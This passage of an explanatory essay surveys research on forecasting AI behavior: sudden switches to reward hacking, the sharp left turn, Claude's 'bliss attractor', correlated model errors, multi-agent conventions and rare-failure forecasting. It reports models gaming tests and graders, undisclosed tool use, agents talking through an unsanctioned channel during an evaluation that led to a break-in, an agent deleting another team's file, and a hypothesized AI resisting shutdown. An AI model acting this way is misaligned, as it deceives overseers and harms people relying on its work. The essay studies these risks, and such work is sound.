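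The decline is smooth if there are many strategies between the honest one and the exploit, each slightly more exploitative and slightly better rewarded than the last. For example, answers can get longer one sentence at a time. In the traffic example, however, a car that merges slowly or halfway probably holds up the highway more than one that merges properly, so no strategy in between earns a high reward.

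Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe geometrically how a small change in reward can make the best strategy jump. In a small simulated world, each strategy can be represented by a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. These points fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction across it. For any reward, at least one corner of the solid scores highest. Turning the direction slightly from the true reward toward a proxy usually leaves the same corner best, but past a critical angle the best strategy jumps to another corner. In their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases as the agent optimized the proxy more strongly, so a flawed proxy often did not cause this decline.

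Real training adds a delay, because it can only reinforce behavior the agent has tried. Suppose an agent cheats in one in 10,000 attempts, and each training step multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.2. It cheats about 1 percent of the time after 25 steps, 48 percent after 50 and 99 percent after 75. The behavior seems to change suddenly, although the odds grow at a constant rate.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained to propose research ideas. A second model judged each idea using the abstract of a real paper. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the data and then rose to nearly 1 by the eleventh. The first model had learned to write placeholders such as "your answer here", and the judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract and gave full marks.

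Researchers can sometimes predict when such a shift will happen. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in which language models solved programming problems and could cheat, for instance by writing their own easy tests. They defined the onset of cheating as the first training step at which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach the onset sooner. The order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate all affected the timing, which varied even between runs with identical settings.

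Their simulator tracks only the probabilities that an attempt at each problem is correct, a hack or something else, without using the network's weights. It estimates from past runs how success on one problem changes these probabilities on the others. The team fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights and used it to predict the median onset under eight new training plans for a model with 4 billion. The predictions were off by 11.3 percent on average. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were off by 23.5 percent, because the runs varied so much.

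The simulator is close to a closed coarse law for reward hacking, and it uses a few thousand probabilities instead of billions of weights. But it requires past runs in which models cheated, a detector for that cheating, and the same pool of problems. It cannot predict when models will start using an exploit that nobody has seen.

Greater capability does not always favor the exploit, since it can also raise the reward from the honest strategy. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all did well on the visible tests. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one.

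### How a switch voids a guarantee

A behavioral guarantee can fail even though all the evidence for it was correct. In the traffic example, this would happen as follows:

1. Developers test small networks, all of which merge.
2. Among cars that merge, smoother driving raises the average speed and shortens commutes, so the two measures improve together.
3. The developers conclude that a high average speed means short commutes, and guarantee a maximum commute time as long as the speed stays high.
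4. They deploy a larger network, for which stopping on the ramp pays better.
5. The average speed stays high but commutes get longer, because the link between them held only for cars that merge.

Testing more small networks would not have helped, since it would only have measured the old strategy more precisely.

Economists know two versions of this problem. Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, in connection with British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in economic data reflect how people behave under existing policies, and that people change their behavior when the policy changes. In past data, high inflation often went with low unemployment. But if a government keeps inflation high to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and adjust wages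 and prices, so any fall in unemployment is unlikely to last.

The smooth curves of Gao and colleagues illustrate Goodhart's law in a case where the agent's strategy doesn't change. The traffic example is closer to the Lucas critique, because the agent switches to a new best strategy when its abilities change. Lucas's remedy was to model people's aims and constraints and work out what they would do under the new policy. For the traffic agent, this means calculating the proxy reward of every available strategy, including parking on the ramp. Predicting a chess player's behavior from the goal of winning is similar. The method works only if someone has already thought of the strategy the agent will choose.

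Developers can also stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues give a stopping rule that provably prevents the true reward from falling during training, provided that developers know an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed limit is too low. Stopping early lost on average between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

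Researchers disagree about whether a model's switch to reward hacking on one task also invalidates guarantees about its behavior on other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), reinforcement learning on a number puzzle that allowed cheating raised one model's rate of hacking on ordinary programming problems from 3 to 17 percent. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, follow up on Anthropic's 2025 finding that models that learn to hack rewards can go on to misbehave in unrelated ways. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to hack, and sometimes found new hacks in new environments, without becoming more broadly misaligned.

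### The sharp left turn

Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that a switch of this kind could affect an AI's behavior as a whole. In his view, many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, so an AI's abilities will at some point extend far beyond what it trained on. He thinks nothing comparable moves its goals toward what its developers want. For example, evolution selected our ancestors for having offspring, but humans invented contraception once they could reason about reproduction.

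Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to follow instructions in games, accept being shut down and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes capable enough to see that it can achieve more of whatever it is pursuing if it keeps running, and it no longer accepts shutdown. Soares calls this a sharp left turn.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind divided the argument into separate claims:

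- An AI's capabilities will generalize to many domains, perhaps to all of them together and in a sudden jump.
- Alignment methods that worked before will then stop working.
- People will fail to intervene in time.

One of them later noted that the more general threat they worry about does not depend on the jump, and probably depends only on a weaker form of the claim about alignment methods. Evidence of gradual progress therefore weakens only part of the case.

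Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. This is evidence against a sudden jump in capability so far. It is much weaker evidence against sudden changes of strategy, because in the example with the honest strategy and the exploit, a steady rise in the agent's skill c can still cause a switch when c passes 5.

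One commenter on Soares's post asked why an AI should learn to pursue goals coherently, for instance by avoiding shutdown, before or at the same time as it becomes superhuman at science. If scientific skill comes much earlier, people could use it to work on alignment first. Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision an AI will have, but remains mostly pessimistic.

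Soares's version is hard to test. He writes that a technical understanding of intelligence or seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a left turn could change his mind, but he does not specify the thresholds. He also concedes that most of the advance evidence he expects has already appeared, so people who are skeptical now may stay skeptical until it is too late.

### Warning signs in learned systems

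An agent can switch strategies without first showing the rising variance that can precede a continuous transition. If the agent finds by chance an exploit that already yields more reward than its current strategy, the switch resembles the freezing of supercooled water, which also begins with a chance event.

A small study posted on an AI forum looked for rising variance in a different setting, conversations of up to 50 turns with Llama-3.1-70B. In 14 conversations the model was told never to use contractions, and in 12 others the user tried to make it break safety rules. The model broke its instructions in 21 of the 26 conversations, most often around turn 10, and 20 of these breaks were abrupt. The variance of its activations did not rise beforehand.

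This is weak evidence that no warning exists. The study covered one model and recorded activations only every fifth turn, so it could have missed a rise between turns 5 and 10. All 12 safety conversations ended in violations, which left no successful ones for comparison. Activations at turn 5 predicted the outcome with 71.4 percent accuracy, which corresponds to 10 of the 14 conversations about contractions. The model broke the rule in 9 of the 14, so always guessing "violation" would have been almost as accurate.

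More specific signs look more promising. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a model with 14 billion weights on programming problems whose tests it could fool in three ways. At intervals during training, they showed it solutions that cheated and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. They scored the model by the share of solutions for which it answered all three questions correctly.

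The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before the model was regularly cheating in a quarter of its attempts. The score also helped predict later cheating beyond what the current rate of cheating could predict. Among saved versions of the model that cheated less than 5 percent of the time, those with a high score cheated in 37 percent of attempts 20 steps later, and those with a low score in 5 percent. However, Beigi and colleagues picked the 0.35 threshold to describe their data, and they knew all three exploits in advance, so their questions might not reveal an exploit they had missed.

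Training updates may reveal reward hacking with less knowledge of the exploit. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the main directions in which the weights move change much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions from clean training delayed the hacking.

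The rate of cheating alone can be misleading. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models tried and failed to rewrite their tests for about the first ten training steps. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly until around step 25, when they returned to cheating with a method that worked. The same pattern appeared with all five random seeds. The problem would have seemed to be gone to a developer who checked at step 20.

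Beigi and colleagues observed something similar after correcting the reward. At about step 180, they switched one copy of their model to the true reward, and its cheating rate fell from 40 to 3 percent, while its score on their questions hardly changed. When they restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, the model was again cheating in a quarter of its attempts after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

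## Language-model agents in conversation and in groups

Developers usually test an agent in many short runs, each with an empty history, then let it work for hours or days. The short runs predict the long one if the agent is ergodic, because a long run then passes through the same situations as the short runs, in the same proportions. But each step depends on the text of earlier steps, so an agent can enter a state that it never leaves.

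Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance at each step of entering such a state, perhaps by writing a false assumption into its notes and relying on it from then on. About 10 percent of runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰) will have entered the state by step 10, and over 99 percent by step 500. On average, the agent spends about 5 percent of its steps in the state during ten-step tests and about 80 percent during 500-step runs. If it also had a 4 percent chance per step of leaving, the share of runs in the state would level off at 20 percent, and a single long run would spend about 20 percent of its steps there.

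Short tests can reveal even a state that an agent cannot leave. In a thousand ten-step tests, about 96 runs would enter it, which is enough to estimate the 1 percent chance per step and calculate the share of runs that will have entered by step 500. But the calculation assumes that the chance is the same at every step. If the agent can enter the state only after step 30, when its own text makes up most of what it reads, ten-step tests will never show it.

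### Where conversations between copies end

Something similar happened when Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other. The system card for Claude 4 (May 2025), which describes the models' safety tests, reports 200 of these open-ended conversations, each 30 turns long. In 90 to 100 percent of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, blank messages or strings of emoji (one conversation contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times).

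Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and did not train the models to reach it. An attractor is a state that a system approaches from many starting points. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before reaching this state, so even thousands of such conversations would have given little hint of it.

Claude Opus 4 also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. If the chance were the same at every turn, it would be about 0.28 percent, and about 75 percent of 500-turn runs would reach the state. This extrapolation is doubtful because the free conversations reached the state only after passing through other stages.

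Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the end state to tiny biases that accumulate when a model's output repeatedly becomes its input. Suppose each reply shifts the tone of a conversation by a random amount, with a mean of 0.2 toward the spiritual and a standard deviation of 1. After one reply, the tone has moved in that direction in 58 percent of conversations. The share rises to 86 percent after 30 replies and 98 percent after 100. A small, steady bias can therefore make the direction of a long conversation much easier to predict than that of the next reply.

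But the direction depends on the model. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic compares several models, using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. The bliss state appeared in 32 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shrank to exchanges of single emoji in 66 percent of cases, and those between copies of Opus 4.6 did so in 57 percent. With Mythos Preview, 55 percent ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation. A forecast based on one model would have been wrong about its successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its later one for Fable 5.1 don't list this experiment, so they don't show where conversations between these newer models end.

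Another experiment with Mythos Preview shows that a long conversation can be predictable in outline even when its details are not. A user repeatedly sent the model only the word "hi". For about seven turns the model remarked on the repetition. It then started some form of entertainment, such as a serialized story, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. Finally, its replies shrank to an emoji or a "hi". Anthropic found this course relatively consistent, although each conversation had its own plot and characters.

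### Detailed balance

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, propose a general law for how agents move between states. By a state they mean everything the agent keeps from one step to the next. They report that these moves tend to obey detailed balance, a property of physical systems in equilibrium. It holds if, in the long run, the system goes from any state f to any state g as often as it goes from g to f:

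π(f)P(g|f) = π(g)P(f|g),

where π(f) is the share of time the system spends in f, and P(g|f) is the chance that it moves to g when it is in f. A system that always goes from A to B to C and back to A does not obey detailed balance, even though it spends a third of its time in each state.

Under detailed balance, each state has a potential V, which works like a height:

log[P(g|f)/P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g).

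The system moves to states of lower potential V more readily than to states of higher potential, and the share of time it spends in a state over the long run is proportional to e^(−V). A state whose potential is lower by 2 is therefore about seven times as common. If agents followed this law, a forecaster could work out these shares by comparing states in pairs, without observing a long run.

In the main experiment, a model received a word whose letters add up to 100 when A counts as 1 and Z as 26, such as "wizards", and had to reply with another such word. The reply became the next state. In about 20,000 attempts, GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different words. Song and colleagues fitted a potential to these moves and found a correlation of 0.77 between the two sides of the equation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they redirected the moves to random words, the same procedure gave 0.15,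 and simulated moves that obeyed detailed balance exactly gave 0.90. An agent that proposed formulas to fit a set of measurements had a correlation of 0.92. Three smaller tasks gave values from 0.58 to 0.84, and two agents whose states were random numbers gave 0.37 and 0.43.

These agents seem to obey detailed balance approximately, but the test covers only pairs of states where the agent moved in both directions, about 1,300 pairs in the formula task. Another 18,935 pairs had moves in only one direction, and violations would be most likely among them. Song and colleagues found that most of these pairs were compatible with detailed balance, but a pair with a single observed move is weak evidence either way.

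Two other models were close to being trapped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only five valid words, and once it reached "attitude", about 98 percent of its attempts to find a new word failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline".

The agents in these experiments kept only one word or formula between steps. Song and colleagues warn that the law may not hold for agents that use many tools or interact heavily with the outside world. This doubt is reasonable because, if every state has a finite potential, every possible move must also be possible in reverse, and an agent can't unsend an email. The law therefore excludes the states that an agent can't leave, which make long runs so different from short tests.

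### Whether the mistakes of copies cancel

A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once. If their mistakes were independent, the share of copies that fail would be easy to forecast, and a majority vote would remove most errors. For example, if three models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8 percent. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong on 10 percent. Even a weak correlation shared by all the copies limits how much averaging can reduce error.

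Different models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

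Some wrong answers appeal to almost everyone, including people, so models can be expected to agree in their errors more often than random choice would predict. But this doesn't obviously explain why more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, agreement was about 5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, but only about 2 points higher when the models had the same developer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

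Kim and colleagues also simulated companies that use language models to screen job applications, each inviting the top quarter of applicants. If 20 companies choose independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent, of applicants get no invitation. When each company used a randomly chosen language model to screen for the same job description, about 20 percent got none. Employers would want some of these shared rejections, because unsuitable applicants should do badly everywhere. But they also mean that other companies' models are less likely to correct one model's mistake.

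Copies of a single model have the same weights, so their mistakes are probably even more alike. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the copies' answers leaves any shared bias in place. The similarity helps a forecaster because a fault found in one copy probably exists in the others. It also makes the total number of failures much harder to predict, since a single unusual input can make all the copies fail together.

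These correlations arise without any contact between models, and contact can add more. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation that led to a break-in at Hugging Face. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the August report by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 of these agents had communicated through an unsanctioned channel.

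### How large a group can agree

A group of agents may follow a simple law even when the agents influence one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, divided a group of agents evenly between two meaningless opinions, such as "k" and "z". At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose its own. The models chose some opinion names slightly more often than others, so the team kept swapping the names at random. This did not work for "yes" and "no", because the bias toward "yes" was too strong.

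Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. At β = 0 an agent chooses at random, and at a very high β it always follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2, and an agent with β = 3 has a 77 percent chance of choosing that opinion. The team tested ten models in groups of 50, and the curve fitted all except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

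A spin in the Curie-Weiss model follows the same rule, with β in place of 1/t, so a lasting majority can form only if β is greater than 1. For example, at β = 1.5 about 93 percent of a large group ends up on one side.

Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force, and how strong depends on the size of the group. When everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, this makes about Ne^(−2β) dissenters, which is fewer than one if

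β > ½ log N,

where log is the natural logarithm. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, the time to reach agreement grows only slowly with the size of the group. Below it, agreement depends on a rare coincidence, and the average wait grows exponentially.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew, because agents followed the majority less reliably when the list was longer. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which the falling β meets the rising threshold. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tried. In one simulation, a group of 150 Llama agents split repeatedly until the groups were small enough to agree.

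De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain informal groups of up to about 200. The comparison is loose, since people do not hold their groups together by reading a list of everyone's opinions. The critical group size is not a critical point in the strict sense, because agreement becomes impossible as the group grows unless the model's β keeps rising.

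*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements and found the same curve, but it defines the critical size differently, as the size at which β falls to 1. Agents recognized a three-to-one majority perfectly in groups of every size. Only their response to weak majorities became less reliable in larger groups. GPT-4o had a β of about 7, compared with 1.9 for DeepSeek, yet it lost consensus first as groups grew. A strong majority force in a small group therefore doesn't reliably predict how a large group will behave.

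The perfect response to strong majorities suggests that a single β can't fully describe a large group. An evenly divided group might stay divided, while a group of the same size that began with a three-to-one majority would soon agree. A forecaster would then need to know the group's initial split as well as which model it used.

### Conventions and committed minorities

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) surveys dangers that arise, or become harder to manage, when AI systems interact. These include phase transitions, in which a small outside change, such as the arrival of a few new agents, abruptly alters how the whole group behaves. The paper uses the term more broadly than physicists do.

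Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether a few agents can have such an effect. The test first required an established convention. In each round of a game, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds, and nothing in its instructions mentioned a wider group. Even so, with three of the four models, groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds per agent. Groups of up to 200 agreed about as quickly.

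Testing agents one at a time would not have shown which letter a group would settle on. In games with just Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 70B chose M first 50.8 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split, yet their groups tended to settle on M. The preference appeared only after agents had interacted. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next 85 percent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Repeated encounters amplified this asymmetry until all the agents used M.

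Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test alignment in groups as well as in single agents. But they found the asymmetry by giving a single agent various short histories, so a forecaster who tests the right histories can detect some group biases without running a group.

Once everyone used the same letter, the team added agents that always chose the other one. Below a threshold number, these committed agents made little difference, but above it the whole group switched. The threshold depended on the model and the letter. With Llama 3 70B, as little as 2 percent was enough, or one agent in a group of 48. With Llama 2 70B, it could take 67 percent, or 16 agents out of 24. Groups based on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In earlier theoretical models, the threshold was between 10 and 40 percent, and in an experiment with people it was about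 25 percent.

The majority-force curve helps to explain why the threshold varies so much. Suppose a share c of a large group is committed to the second opinion and everyone else follows the curve. If u is the average opinion of the others, then

m = (1 − c)u − c and u = tanh(βm).

A majority for the first opinion can survive only while these equations have a solution with m above zero. That solution disappears when c reaches about 9 percent at β = 1.5 and about 24 percent at β = 3. The solution always disappears by the time c reaches 50 percent, however strong the majority force, because committed agents then make up half of the group.

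The game with letters follows different rules, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that the 67 percent threshold reflects a preference for the established letter as well as a tendency to follow the majority. A preference for the other letter would explain how a single agent could overturn a convention. Predicting such a shift would require measuring both the tendency to follow the majority and the preference for a letter, and that preference may appear only after agents have interacted a few times.

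## Predicting rare failures in use from tests

A developer may test a language-model agent thousands of times, alone and in groups, without seeing a serious failure. After release, the agent may run a billion times. The average test result is of little use for predicting how many failures to expect, because a behavioral guarantee concerns the worst outcomes, however rare.

Suppose one agent loses a dollar on every task, and another loses a million dollars on one task in a million and nothing on the rest. Both lose a dollar per task on average, but only the first can be guaranteed never to lose more than 100 dollars on a task. In a test of 1,000 tasks, the second agent would look better 99.9 percent of the time, because the test would not include the task it fails.

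A model that usually answers easy questions correctly may still not do so consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

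The size of this drop depends on whether the mistakes are independent, as it does for answers that count only if every token is right. A model that is right 97 percent of the time would get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time if its mistakes are independent, and 97 percent of the time if it always fails on the same questions. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in four tries, so their figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

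### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, one can set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about −ln 0.05, which is 3.0. The upper bound is therefore

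p ≈ 3/n.

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this estimate, 3 divided by the number of tests, the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 percent. At the upper bound, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests can't establish that.

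Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure. Even then, a model that failed at exactly that rate would have a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in a billion uses. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training, that fails thousands of times in an evaluation but works after perhaps a million attempts in real use.

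The rule also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. This matters for behavior that is hard to spot. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the successful attempts involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from a benchmark of this kind. The first percentage counts only successful attempts, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

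### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only whether a model failed does not show how likely it was to fail. A model that refused a dangerous request might have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying, or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that no test has yet produced.

The researchers call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. Sampling many answers to the same query gives an estimate, but when the probability is tiny, this takes a very large number of samples. For most of their experiments, they instead chose a specific harmful sentence for each topic and calculated how likely the model was to write it. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so this calculation takes a single pass through the network, even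 if the model would write the sentence only once in a million answers.

Their forecast has four steps:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. It is about −2.6 for one in a million, −2.2 for one in 10,000 and 0.4 for one half.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of test queries that score at least as high, and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b.
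4. To forecast the highest score among n future queries, extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws. For many kinds of random draws, the distribution of the largest approaches one of only three types as the number of draws grows. For one of these types, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of draws above a high score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues chose this type by analogy with scaling laws, since searching more queries for the worst one resembles training for longer. They offer this as an intuition, so the evidence for the choice has to come from how well the forecasts work.

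The line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Suppose p is typically 1 in a million for the worst of 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. The factor is then two thirds, because −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4. The forecast for p is about 1 in 460 among 10,000 queries, 1 in 60 among 100,000 and 1 in 15 among a million. A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure, but a user who found the worst of 100,000 queries and sent it 60 times would probably get the harmful answer.

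The total risk can be high even if no single query is likely to elicit a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the team used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72 percent were, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more.

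The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low in 72 percent of cases and had an average error of about 250-fold. It fits typical queries well but extreme ones poorly.

The team also used a more realistic measure on a smaller scale, sampling answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a key term. In some cases, the worst test query produced the term less than half the time, but the worst later query produced it more than half the time. The method forecast this change in 75 percent of those cases.

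Another experiment examined misaligned answers when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a task, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points on questions where no tested prompt had pushed that probability above one half. Developers most need forecasts in those cases. The team acknowledges that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in open-ended tasks.

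All these forecasts extend to at most a thousand times the number of test queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but they would have had to generate billions of queries to check.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating probabilities too small to find by random sampling. In one method, importance sampling, researchers make the rare event more common and then correct for this. For example, if they sample from a distribution in which a certain failure is 1,000 times as likely, they count each failure as a thousandth of one.

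*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies rare outputs, because a query that looks harmless in one sample may still occasionally produce a harmful answer. According to the forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures*, the paper's version of importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and the post describes a method that needs even fewer. But a twentyfold reduction from three billion samples would still leave 150 million.

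### What the forecasts assume

The rule of three and the extreme-value forecast both require queries to be independent and to come from the same distribution in testing and in use. The forecast also requires a regular tail, meaning that the rarest failures continue the pattern of the less rare ones.

Tests are often less independent than they seem. Suppose 10,000 tests consist of 100 situations with 100 wordings each, and the model either fails on every wording of a situation or on none. This gives the developer only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03 to 3 percent. Copies of a model in use also share faults, so failures may occur in large batches even if the predicted average rate is right.

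Agents can also copy failures from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, which could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a cheat that had passed the check. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

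A rate measured on isolated agents can therefore be far too low for a group. Suppose every cheat reaches three agents that haven't seen one before, and each copies it with probability 0.44. One cheat then leads to about 1.3 more on average. Because this is more than one, a single case can spread through much of the network.

A small change in the queries can also change the failure rate greatly. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess, with a chess engine available. The model used the engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it used the engine in none of five attempts. Five attempts are enough to show that the rate fell, because the exact form of the rule of three puts it above 86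 percent with the first prompt and below 45 percent with the second, each at 95 percent confidence. Hoang concludes that the first prompt was ambiguous, so it is unclear whether using the engine was cheating.

Kouremetis found a similar effect across 22 models. Instructions against cheating, the strictest of which threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but for four of the models such a prompt increased cheating. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure, which a detector designed for web searches would miss.

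Jones and colleagues did not study such changes in distribution. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but note that attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it.

The assumption of a regular tail does not hold if a model has a separate, rare way of failing. Suppose it always fails on queries that contain a certain phrase, which appears in one query in a million. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1 percent chance of including the phrase. Without it, the ten highest scores come from ordinary queries, and the fitted line does not reflect the problem. A billion uses would then include 1,000 failures that the forecast left out. If someone published the phrase and it began to appear in one query out of 100, there would be ten million such failures. A change of distribution can thus make the worst cases much more likely, which Wu and Hilton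 mention as a reason to estimate tiny probabilities.

The pattern also fails when an agent switches to a new strategy as it becomes more capable, because its earlier near misses all came from the old strategy.

### From one model to the next

Developers take a risk when they reuse measurements from an earlier or related model, as Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows. The security company launched this public record of safety tests in December 2026. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

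| Model | Company | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
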